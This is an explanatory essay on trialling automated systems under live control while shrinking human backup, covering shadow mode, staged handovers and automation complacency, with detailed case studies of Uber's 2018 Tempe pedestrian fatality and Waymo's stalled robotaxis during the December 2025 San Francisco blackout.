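# Trials in which AI takes live control while the human backup is reduced

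## Three ways to try out an automated system, and what the human backup does

An organization that automates a task usually tries the new system on real work before relying on it. During the trial it keeps a human backup, which is a group of people who can notice a failure, stop the system, do its work themselves and repair the damage. Such trials now take place on public roads, on stock exchanges, in hospitals and in customer service departments, and they differ greatly in how much the system may do and how many people back it up.

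Suppose an online shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day. Ten clerks handle 100 each, reading the message, looking up the order, and paying or refusing the refund. The shop acquires an AI system that can do the same work. The shop can run the system silently beside the clerks, which engineers call shadow mode. It can hand over authority in steps, which is called a staged handover. Or it can give the system live control, so that payments and refusals go out without a person approving each one.

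### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the system receives every real request and logs its decision, but nobody acts on it. Hospitals call this a silent trial. If the system is an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to take actions such as sending messages or changing records), the people running the trial also have to block those actions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes this stage as one where the system receives real inputs but changes nothing in outside systems and does nothing irreversible.

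*Shadow mode deployments*, a blog post by the software engineer nlathia, describes a case close to the refund shop. A team wanted to send customers automatic answers but had trained its classifiers on old conversations with unreliable labels. The team ran the classifiers on live conversations and logged what they would have done, but sent nothing to customers, and had staff judge a sample. Within days it knew how often the proposed answers were right and how many suitable cases the classifiers missed.

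The simplest score is agreement. *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (2025) sets out a procedure in which a person decides each case without seeing the system's decision, and the score is the share of cases in which the two match. If the refund system and the clerks differ on 80 of 1,000 requests, the score is 0.92. A system that scores below the target goes back to its engineers. A high score doesn't show that the decisions are correct, though. If the clerks have always wrongly refused claims for goods damaged in the post, a system that learned from their records will score very well by making the same mistake.

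Shadow mode also reveals things nobody was looking for. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for smaller companies, mentions missing data, fragile connections between programs, and undocumented correction work that employees do.

A silent system cannot show the effect of its own actions. Once customers learn that the word "broken" gets a refund, more of them will write it, and the logs from when clerks did the work don't contain those messages. Self-driving researchers have measured a similar gap. They distinguish open-loop tests, which compare the path that software proposes with the one a human driver took, from closed-loop tests, in which the software drives in a simulator and the traffic reacts. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that the software's own driving produces the situations in a closed-loop test, whereas an open-loop test uses those that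 the human's driving produced.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, gathered published results for seven driving systems and found no reliable relation between closeness to the human path and performance in simulation (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). The system that stayed closest to the human path had the second-worst driving score. One possible explanation is that the car drifts slightly, meets a situation the human driver was never in, and drifts further. A composite score that covers collisions, leaving the road and progress tracked performance in simulation much more closely, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. But the system that ranked third on that score came fifth in simulated driving, because it was so cautious that it was penalized for slowness. These samples are tiny and come from a simulator, but they suggest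 that the refund shop should grade logged decisions against its refund policy as well as against what the clerks did.

Nor does shadow mode say anything about rescue. The clerks are still doing all the work, so there is nothing to rescue.

### Staged handover

A staged handover gives the system authority in steps. Each step limits the system's scope or requires a human check, and the organization later relaxes that limit or check. The refund system might first draft decisions for a clerk to approve, then pay claims under $20 on its own, then claims under $100. Another common method is to turn the system on for a small share of traffic (nlathia suggests 5 percent) and raise the share as long as nothing breaks.

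*Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a prototype for dispatching work in mines with three settings. In the first, the software suggests and the dispatcher decides. In the second, the software acts once the dispatcher approves. In the third, it acts alone, within a list of reversible actions that people authorized beforehand. *Toward Trusted Onboard AI* (2025) proposes that satellite operators first approve actions one by one, then in groups, and finally let trusted categories of actions run on their own. The project left those phases to future work, so it has no results from them.

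At some point in such a sequence, the person's role changes in kind. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a person a "gate" if nothing happens without their approval, and a "switch" if the system proceeds unless they intervene. On a clerk's screen, "pay when I click" (a gate) and "pay in ten minutes unless I object" (a switch) can look almost the same. But if the clerk goes to lunch, the refunds wait in the first case and all go out in the second. In the second case, the shop has moved to live control for those requests, even if its project plan calls the stage something else.

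Unlike shadow mode, a staged handover shows the effects of the system's actions and lets the shop practise a rescue. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places a limited release after shadow mode and allows full deployment only once engineers have tested monitoring and rollback to the earlier system. But each stage tests a rescue only at that stage's scale. If the system fails while handling 5 percent of the day's 1,000 requests, the ten clerks take on 50 extra cases, or five each. Their success with those is poor evidence that they could cope if all 1,000 came back.

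### Live control

Live control simultaneously tests the system's decisions, customers' reactions to them, how the system handles the load, and the rescue if something fails. It also puts the public at risk, because the system may refuse a valid claim from a customer who did not volunteer for a trial and may never learn that there was one.

People can still watch a system that has live control. Usage data for Claude Code, a programming agent, show users moving towards that arrangement. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent among newer users. Anthropic, which makes the agent, takes this as a sign of active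 monitoring. That is a reasonable interpretation, but a count of interruptions doesn't include the bad actions that nobody noticed.

### Notice, stop, take over, repair

Suppose the refund system misreads a date format and starts refusing every claim on orders delivered in December. Recovery involves four jobs. Someone has to notice the problem, perhaps from a jump in refusals or from angry emails. Someone has to stop the system, ideally with a kill switch, which halts its actions at once. The clerks have to handle incoming requests while the system is off, which makes them the fallback. And someone has to find every customer who was wrongly refused, pay them, and correct the fault.

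The human backup's jobs can be split among several people. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) describes control centres in which a fleet manager watches many automated vehicles for abnormalities, a remote operator deals with one vehicle at a time, and a field operator goes to the vehicle when remote help fails.

How hard it is to stop and take over depends on the work. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) distinguishes processes that an operator can shut down from those that somebody must stabilize, such as an aircraft in flight. Where shutting down is simple and inexpensive, the machinery should do it automatically. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. If engineers cannot build a reliable one and the consequences of failure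 are unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the process. Refunds are easy to stop because the shop can pause them for a day and lose little beyond goodwill.

Repair can be the longest job. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that an agent's wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, when many later decisions already depend on it. Without a record of every step, the people making the repair may not know where to begin.

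### How organizations reduce the backup

The obvious way to reduce the human backup is to employ fewer people, which mostly weakens its ability to take over and to repair mistakes. If the shop keeps two of its ten clerks, they can still spot a fault and press the kill switch. But they can then process only 200 of the 1,000 requests that arrive each day, so the backlog grows by 800 a day even before anyone starts correcting the wrongful refusals.

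A company can also keep its staff and give each person more systems to watch. Each person is then less able to notice problems, and less able to take over when one event makes many systems need help at once. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies from a US military program in which one person supervised 100 robots, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. By contrast, in the experiment on remote vehicle operators in *Introducing ROADS* (2025), people coped with several requests at once, within limits, and were more satisfied with two than with one. But they were alert and fresh, which an operator late in a shift may not be.

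One weakness of watching is automation complacency, a decline in a person's watchfulness over a system that is usually right. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it arises when other manual tasks compete for the person's attention, it affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. A manager who gives the clerk other duties because the refund system "hardly needs watching" creates those conditions. A mandatory click is only a partial defence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who are repeatedly asked for permission stop paying close attention to what they permit.

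A reviewer who sees an action only after the system has taken it can't stop it. Baum and Laux note that such a reviewer can change only future decisions. Mistakes in anything already sent have to be fixed afterward.

A person who reviews only a sample of decisions is less likely to notice a fault, especially a rare one. A clerk who reads a random 50 of the day's 1,000 decisions will almost certainly see a fault that affects 200 of them. If the fault affects only ten, the clerk has about a 60 percent chance of seeing none of them. Huo and colleagues recommend combining regular sampling with automatic alerts for unusual sequences of actions, which makes more sense than sampling alone.

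Distance mostly weakens the human backup's ability to take over and to make repairs on site. A remote vehicle operator has to understand a situation quickly from video, vehicle data and maps, and cannot move a broken car by hand. At the refund shop, the equivalent is a contractor abroad who can read the log but cannot access the payment system.

The human backup can also weaken through loss of practice, which a staffing chart doesn't show because the number of staff stays the same. People who are out of practice are worse at taking over and at diagnosing problems so they can be repaired. They may also be worse at noticing problems, since a clerk who no longer handles refunds may not recognize a bad one.

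### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's argument centres on loss of practice. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

Monitoring goes badly because, as psychologists already knew, even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is faulty. Making the operator keep a written log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The operator must also judge whether the machine is doing the job well, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator.

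Taking over is worse. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent a long time watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of how the process behaves is harder to recall when it is seldom needed. The operator also lacks a feel for the plant's current state, which manual operators used to acquire by coming in a quarter to half an hour before their shift. Yet the operator has to take over when something has gone wrong and the work demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training people. The paper's remedies are a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator.

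Later evidence mostly fits. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) discusses a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). After clinics introduced AI assistance, the detection rate for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in procedures without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so a change in patients or in effort could explain part of the fall. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) found that in a simulated air traffic control task, people with less automation were faster to resolve the conflicts it missed.

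Nobody in the refund shop has to stabilize anything within seconds, so not all of the argument applies there, but the part about skill does. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A six-week trial relies on such skills too. The clerks who rescue it were handling refunds by hand two months earlier, so their performance is weak evidence of how well the same rescue would go three years later.

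### Why organizations cut backup during a trial

The most obvious reason is money. A shop that runs the new system and keeps all ten clerks pays for both and saves nothing. Practice also costs money, because working by hand is slower and gets less done than using the automation. In nuclear power, the regulator imposes this cost. Gan and Gan report that a licensed US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role each quarter, or complete 40 supervised hours before resuming it.

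Without such a rule, good automation weakens the case for paying for practice. Gan and Gan model an organization in which human skill and an automated checker both help to catch errors. With a better checker, additional human skill catches fewer extra errors while the checker works, so the organization funds less practice. In their numerical illustration, the best checker raises detection in normal operation from 86.8 to 99.3 percent. The organization then keeps no routine practice, and when the checker first fails, its staff catch 21.5 percent of errors, against 75.0 percent in the organization with the weakest checker. These numbers depend on the parameters chosen. The loss of skill does not depend on carelessness, because the managers in the model foresee it and accept it.

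Davenport and Srinivasan's *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance* (2026) reports from a survey of executives that many companies are cutting staff in anticipation of what AI might soon do, before they have the savings. The survey reached over 1,000 executives in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claimed 1,100 percent increase in AI-driven layoffs in 2025 might be misleading*. It covers headcount in general, so it is only indirect evidence about trials, but a company that has already dismissed its clerks because of a forecast has decided how large its human backup will be before the trial begins.

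The other reason is to show that the system works alone. When a clerk approves every refund, an investor can fairly ask whether the software or the clerk is doing the work. Removing the clerk answers that question, which no agreement score can do. There seems to be an audience for such a demonstration. NJBIA's *Survey finds 6 in 10 companies make AI the scapegoat for layoffs* reports a Resume.org poll of 1,000 hiring managers in which 59 percent admitted stressing AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than money trouble. The survey is weak and covers only a related question, so it should not carry much weight.

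But the display does not require sending the clerks home. The shop could let the system pay refunds unaided, keep all ten clerks on call and in practice, and record every time they step in. It would then be paying for both the system and the clerks, which is the expense it hoped to avoid.

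## Uber's test cars in Tempe: from two safety operators to one

In the autumn of 2017, Uber cut the human backup in its self-driving test cars from two people to one. About five months later, on the night of 18 March 2018, one of those cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car.

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB had the car's sensor logs and a video of the person in the driver's seat, so it could reconstruct the last seconds before the collision almost to the tenth of a second.

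The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The software drove the car on a fixed 11.2-mile loop. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. In Baum and Laux's terms, Vasquez was a switch, because the car kept driving unless she acted.

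### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Radar picks up Herzberg; the car is doing 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | The car continues |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | The car continues |
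| 2.6 | Bicycle, at first standing still, then moving along the next lane | The car continues |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Steering around is no longer possible; the software holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | Bicycle | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car sounds its first alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
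| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The car slowed slightly before the impact only because its planned route turned right at the next junction. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The NTSB traces the failure to a few design choices. Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been. It treated an object without a history as stationary or as following its lane like a vehicle. As a result, it tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds as she walked across the road without identifying that she was crossing. The software also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them and operators encountered them routinely.

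Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. When only hard braking could prevent a collision, the software waited a second to check that the hazard was real or to let the operator take over. The car did not alert the operator with a sound when the delay began. If braking to the software's limit could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car did so. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

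The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's set-up turned both off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom got a similar result on a test track, where the standard car either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it. With the Volvo system off and Uber's software limiting its own emergency braking, Vasquez was the only remaining safeguard.

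### What the second operator did

When Vasquez joined in June 2017, each test car carried a pilot in the driver's seat and a co-pilot beside them with a laptop. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the co-pilot identified abnormal driving, called out road signs, helped navigate and talked to the base. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes a routine in which the driver named each cyclist, pedestrian or stop sign aloud and the co-pilot confirmed on the laptop that the software had detected it. This routine must also have tested the driver's attention, since a driver looking at a phone would have had nothing to call out.

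After the crash, an Uber spokesperson told CityLab (2018) that the second operator had been there only to take notes, and that safety had always been the responsibility of the person behind the wheel. On paper, taking control of the car was that person's job. But two former operators told CityLab that the co-pilot had helped indirectly with safety, and one of them said co-pilots watched the sidewalks for people about to step into traffic.

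According to the NTSB, Uber went from two safety operators per car to one in September and October 2017. Vasquez began working alone on 25 October. CityLab dated the change to towards the end of 2017, while Fortune (2018), citing the New York Times, dated it to October and reported that some employees had raised safety concerns.

Uber's explanations for the change also varied. It told CityLab that staff could make the notes from the car's logs after it returned to base. It told the NTSB that a new dashboard tablet had made the task simple enough for one person, and that the change let it put more test cars on the road. According to Wired, some employees heard that Uber wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles, but Uber says cost was not a factor. Whatever the motive, running more cars with fewer people in each saves labour per mile.

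The remaining operator now had to watch the road, keep both hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, take over in an emergency, and use the tablet to mark anything unusual. Marking an event took only one or two touches, but the operator had to look away from the road to do it. In a two-person car, the driver could leave that task to the second operator.

Uber had plenty of operators overall, with 254 at the Tempe site for 40 cars, along with 16 supervisors. The operators worked in shifts that covered most of the day and night, and Vasquez's ran from 4 pm to 2:30 am. But Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car, and nobody at the base could make up for that within seconds.

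Uber removed the second operator at about the time the cars stopped needing frequent intervention, which made the remaining operator's job harder. In March 2017 the cars had averaged 0.67 miles between human interventions on one Tempe loop, according to figures that CityLab cites. A former operator who worked on the same loop as Vasquez said that an hour or two could later pass without one. Christian Gerdes, an engineering professor at Stanford, told CityLab that older automation was in some ways safer because it failed often enough to keep drivers ready.

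### Who watched the operators

Each car had a camera pointing at the driver, but no one watched it live. Managers sometimes checked recordings afterwards. Uber told the NTSB that these checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct, and it could not document how often they happened. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It fired nine and retrained the others.

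Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had received a bonus for her work in late 2017. On the night of the crash, she looked down towards the bottom of the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car would hit Herzberg one lap later. If she looked down habitually, even an occasional review of recordings might have caught it.

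The Advanced Technologies Group had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager for its road operations. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also did that job. The NTSB concluded that the group had an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB uses "safety culture" to mean an organization's shared attitudes and routines for handling risk.

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed a warning to executives and lawyers. Fortune (2018) quotes him as writing that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that several operators seemed poorly vetted or trained. According to Wired, he also urged Uber to bring back the second operator and cut the fleet sharply.

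### Would a second person have prevented the death?

The NTSB found that removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do and took away a safeguard, and that weak supervision made matters worse. It did not say whether a second operator would have changed the outcome. It did find that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

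Raj Rajkumar, who leads research on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told CityLab in the weeks after the crash that Herzberg might have lived if the driver had seen her even half a second earlier, and that the lack of a second pair of eyes was a problem. Data published later suggest that an extra half second would not have prevented the collision. Vasquez took about a second from looking up to turning the wheel. If Vasquez had looked up half a second sooner and braked as hard as the road allowed, the car would have lost about 10 mph and hit Herzberg at roughly 30 mph. Herzberg might have survived an impact at that speed.

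The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculates that it could have stopped in time if full braking had begun within the next 1.9 seconds. For a warning to prevent the collision, the co-pilot would have had to look up from the laptop, spot Herzberg and shout, and Vasquez would have had to look up, understand and brake, all within that time. A slower response could still have made the impact less severe.

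A second person in the car would probably have prevented this death, mostly by keeping Vasquez's eyes on the road, though this is an inference about how people behave in company and no investigator has established it. Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, took a photo with a phone on the first day of driving alone, and Flavio Beltran took one in Tempe in early 2018. Both told Wired that they would never have done it with a colleague in the car, but Uber had fired them, so they had a reason to share the blame. Uber's count of 18 phone violations also includes several months of two-person crews, with no breakdown, so a colleague may not have stopped every offence. But taking a photo takes seconds, whereas the television show on Vasquez's account streamed for the entire trip.

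### The objection to blaming complacency

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

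Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds this ranking astonishing. The NTSB accepts that people are very bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and describes how Uber gave Vasquez exactly that task. Yet it puts her failure first. Green argues that the term "automation complacency" places the fault in the operator's head when it belongs to the circumstances, and that nobody could have watched the same monotonous road with full attention for 73 laps. In Green's reading, accident investigators use "probable cause" as a technical term for the last link in the chain, but the public hears it as blame. (The NTSB's report does state that the agency does not assign fault or blame.)

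Google's experience supports Green. Wired reports that in 2013 Google let employees use its self-driving cars on their commutes and told them to watch the road. Some of them typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes or slept. Google ended the experiment within weeks and decided to aim for cars that needed no human driver.

The show started streaming at 9:16 pm, a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so Vasquez's attention did not simply wear out over the next 39 minutes. The NTSB says she was looking at her personal phone. Her lawyers said that phone was on the passenger seat and that she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She had earlier told investigators that she was using the tablet, but its log recorded no activity at that point.

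Green focuses on why Vasquez felt safe looking away, and attributes it to 72 laps on which nothing had happened. This is a good argument against Uber's test plan. Streaming a television show while driving at 44 mph is hard to excuse, but a plan that works only if none of 254 operators ever does so is just as hard to excuse. Green is less convincing in suggesting that some normal drivers would also have hit Herzberg. In a test under the same street lighting, a police officer driving the car could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, although the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

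In a statement attached to the NTSB report, Bruce Landsberg, then the agency's vice chairman, attributed automation complacency to Uber's managers as well as to the operator. He wrote that Uber had dropped the observer because everything was going so well. Unlike the operator, the managers had months to reconsider.

### What Uber changed, and the legal outcome

Uber halted its road tests the day after the crash and closed the Tempe site in May. It resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Every car again carried two people. Uber's procedures now explicitly required the person in the passenger seat to monitor the road and the software as well, a safety role that its spokesperson had said the old co-pilot never had. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited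 time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two, whereas the old limit was ten hours of driving.

Uber also changed its software so that it no longer waited a second before emergency braking and could brake hard even if that would only reduce the force of a crash. The software now kept an object's history when the classification changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a revised version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Volvo's emergency braking, a working safeguard that Uber had turned off because it conflicted with Uber's own radars, now stayed on. Uber had resolved the conflict in at most nine months by moving its radars to a different frequency.

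An Arizona prosecutor decided in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable (CityLab, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR reports that the defence lawyer told the court a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put Vasquez in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Uber's procedures had also made her responsible for tagging since October 2017, but according to the tablet's log, she was not tagging when the car hit Herzberg.

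## Driverless taxis in San Francisco: many cars asking a small remote team for help

Waymo's taxis drive themselves with no safety operator on board. The company began as Google's self-driving project, which stopped relying on human drivers as a safeguard after its 2013 trial with commuting employees. Waymo's human backup works in offices far from the cars, where nobody watches a particular car or can brake for it. Staff answer questions from the cars, which the industry calls remote assistance. This takes far fewer people than Uber's one operator per car, but it works only if the cars don't all need answers at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco set off more requests than the staff could keep up with.

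### How a car gets advice

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of road works where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) adds details of what happens at the company's end. The process has six steps:

1. The car's software cannot tell which lane the cones close, so it sends a question to the remote team. The software stays in control of the car in the meantime, and it usually resolves the question before anyone answers.
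2. Waymo's dispatching system passes the question to a free assistant who has passed the test for that type of request.
3. The assistant looks at live video from the car and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video.
4. The assistant answers. In harder cases, the assistant can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path.
5. The software checks the advice against current sensor data and can follow it, delay it or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car held off from a proposed path because a cyclist was about to enter it.
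6. The assistant returns to a pool and takes the next request, from whichever car sends one.

On average, a car gets an answer within seconds. If the advice doesn't get the car moving, a roadside crew drives it away. Remote staff cannot steer. The closest they come is a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, and by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

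Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. About half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and half in two cities in the Philippines. Only a senior group called the Event Response Team handles collisions, calls with the police and towing. All of its members work in the United States, so presumably fewer than 35 of them are on duty at once.

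Waymo's ratio of 43 cars to one assistant isn't directly comparable to Uber's ratio because the jobs are different. Vasquez had to watch one car continuously, whereas Waymo's assistants answer requests for help without monitoring any car. Whether 70 assistants are enough depends on how often cars request help, how long each answer takes, and how many requests arrive at once.

### The number that companies keep secret

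In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies that run driverless vehicles how often their vehicles request remote help, among other questions. All seven refused to answer that question, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo replied that the figure was a trade secret and would reveal little about its software, since most requests need no human answer. It also said that the rate per mile had fallen considerably.

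Markey wants the figure because it would show how autonomous the cars are. It matters at least as much for staffing, because without it nobody outside the company can work out how large a surge in requests the remote team could handle.

The report's other complaints are weaker. Markey objects that Waymo is the only company to use overseas staff, who hold Philippine driving licences, and that their connection is slower. A signal takes about 250 milliseconds one way to or from the Philippines, compared with 150 for the American centres. When staff answer a question about traffic cones, the extra tenth of a second is small compared with the time they need to look and respond. The delay would matter a great deal if they were steering, so Markey has better reason to worry about Tesla, whose remote operators may drive a car at up to 10 mph.

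Two of the other replies to Markey show how a company can plan for an overloaded team. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors its remote staff's workload and, if it gets too high, offers fewer cars, brings in more staff or moves work to another centre. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo told Markey that its cars can also find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the remote team. In the San Francisco blackout, however, the cars were still in contact, but the remote team answered late.

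### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of PG&E's customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are trained to do, but it sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that the car may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced this check as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars.

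A car that asks for this confirmation waits for an answer, so when Waymo's assistants fell behind, the cars stood still instead of driving on. In Baum and Laux's terms, the assistant is a gate at that junction, whereas Vasquez was a switch. Stopping is much safer for a person crossing the road, but a car stopped in a junction can delay a fire engine.

According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services, some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 pm Waymo began recalling some cars because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level, and the remote team's answers slowed down. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began parking the cars or calling them back. It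 resumed service the next day.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which, under the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. San Francisco's county transportation authority, the SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, of which there were about two per car. The agency also reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, which is consistent with the remaining 4 percent.

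Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic jams and other people's erratic driving. Its cars also successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Both points are fair, but the count of stops doesn't show how long each one lasted beyond two minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that in January the company had also withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret. It disclosed the 1,593 stops three weeks later.

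According to the SFCTA, at least three cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

The city's emergency staff had a hotline for such cases. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, director of the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the hearing that dispatchers called it 31 times. One staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, contrasted this with the 30 seconds that the law requires, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Mayor Daniel Lurie reached Waymo's executives almost immediately, but the city can't rely on its mayor to report blocked ambulances routinely.

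Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline. The hotline, meant for help with stuck cars, was therefore slow when the most cars were stuck.

### Why a small excess of requests causes long waits

A remote team can cope well one hour and badly the next. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70 assistants each take 30 seconds per request. Each can clear 120 requests an hour, so the team can clear 8,400. The table gives the result for three levels of demand, none of which is Waymo's actual demand.

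| Requests per hour | Backlog after one hour | Backlog after three hours | Wait for a new request after three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | None | None | Very short |
| 9,000 | 600 | 1,800 | About 13 minutes |
| 12,000 | 3,600 | 10,800 | About 77 minutes |

At 6,000 requests an hour, the team has time to spare and cars wait almost no time for help. If demand rises by half, to 9,000, the backlog grows by 600 requests every hour. After three hours, a car that sends a request has 1,800 others ahead of it and waits 13 minutes. If demand then falls back to 6,000, the team needs 45 minutes to clear the backlog.

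The time per answer matters just as much. A junction full of stranded cars and people waving is harder to understand on a screen than an ordinary one, so answers can take longer. If each takes 45 seconds, the team clears only 5,600 requests an hour and falls behind even at demand it could handle before.

A shortage of staff doesn't obviously explain what happened in the blackout. If each of the 7,000 crossings at dark signals had produced one 30-second request, 70 people could have answered them all in 50 minutes, and the crossings were spread over a whole day. Perhaps the requests came in bursts. If all 829 cars had asked at the same moment, the last would have waited about six minutes and roughly 550 would have waited more than two. Perhaps answers took much longer than 30 seconds, cars asked more than once, or only some of the assistants were certified to answer this question. Waymo hasn't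 published enough to tell, and its figure of 70 is for February, not the night of the blackout.

Waymo may also have managed the queue of requests badly. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests this as one of several explanations, because companies in this industry often have inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. Delays can then grow longer than the staff shortage alone would cause. Some of the stalled cars were also blocking other Waymos. An assistant may have to free one car before advice to the next can help, which is difficult if the company's system treats every car as a separate case.

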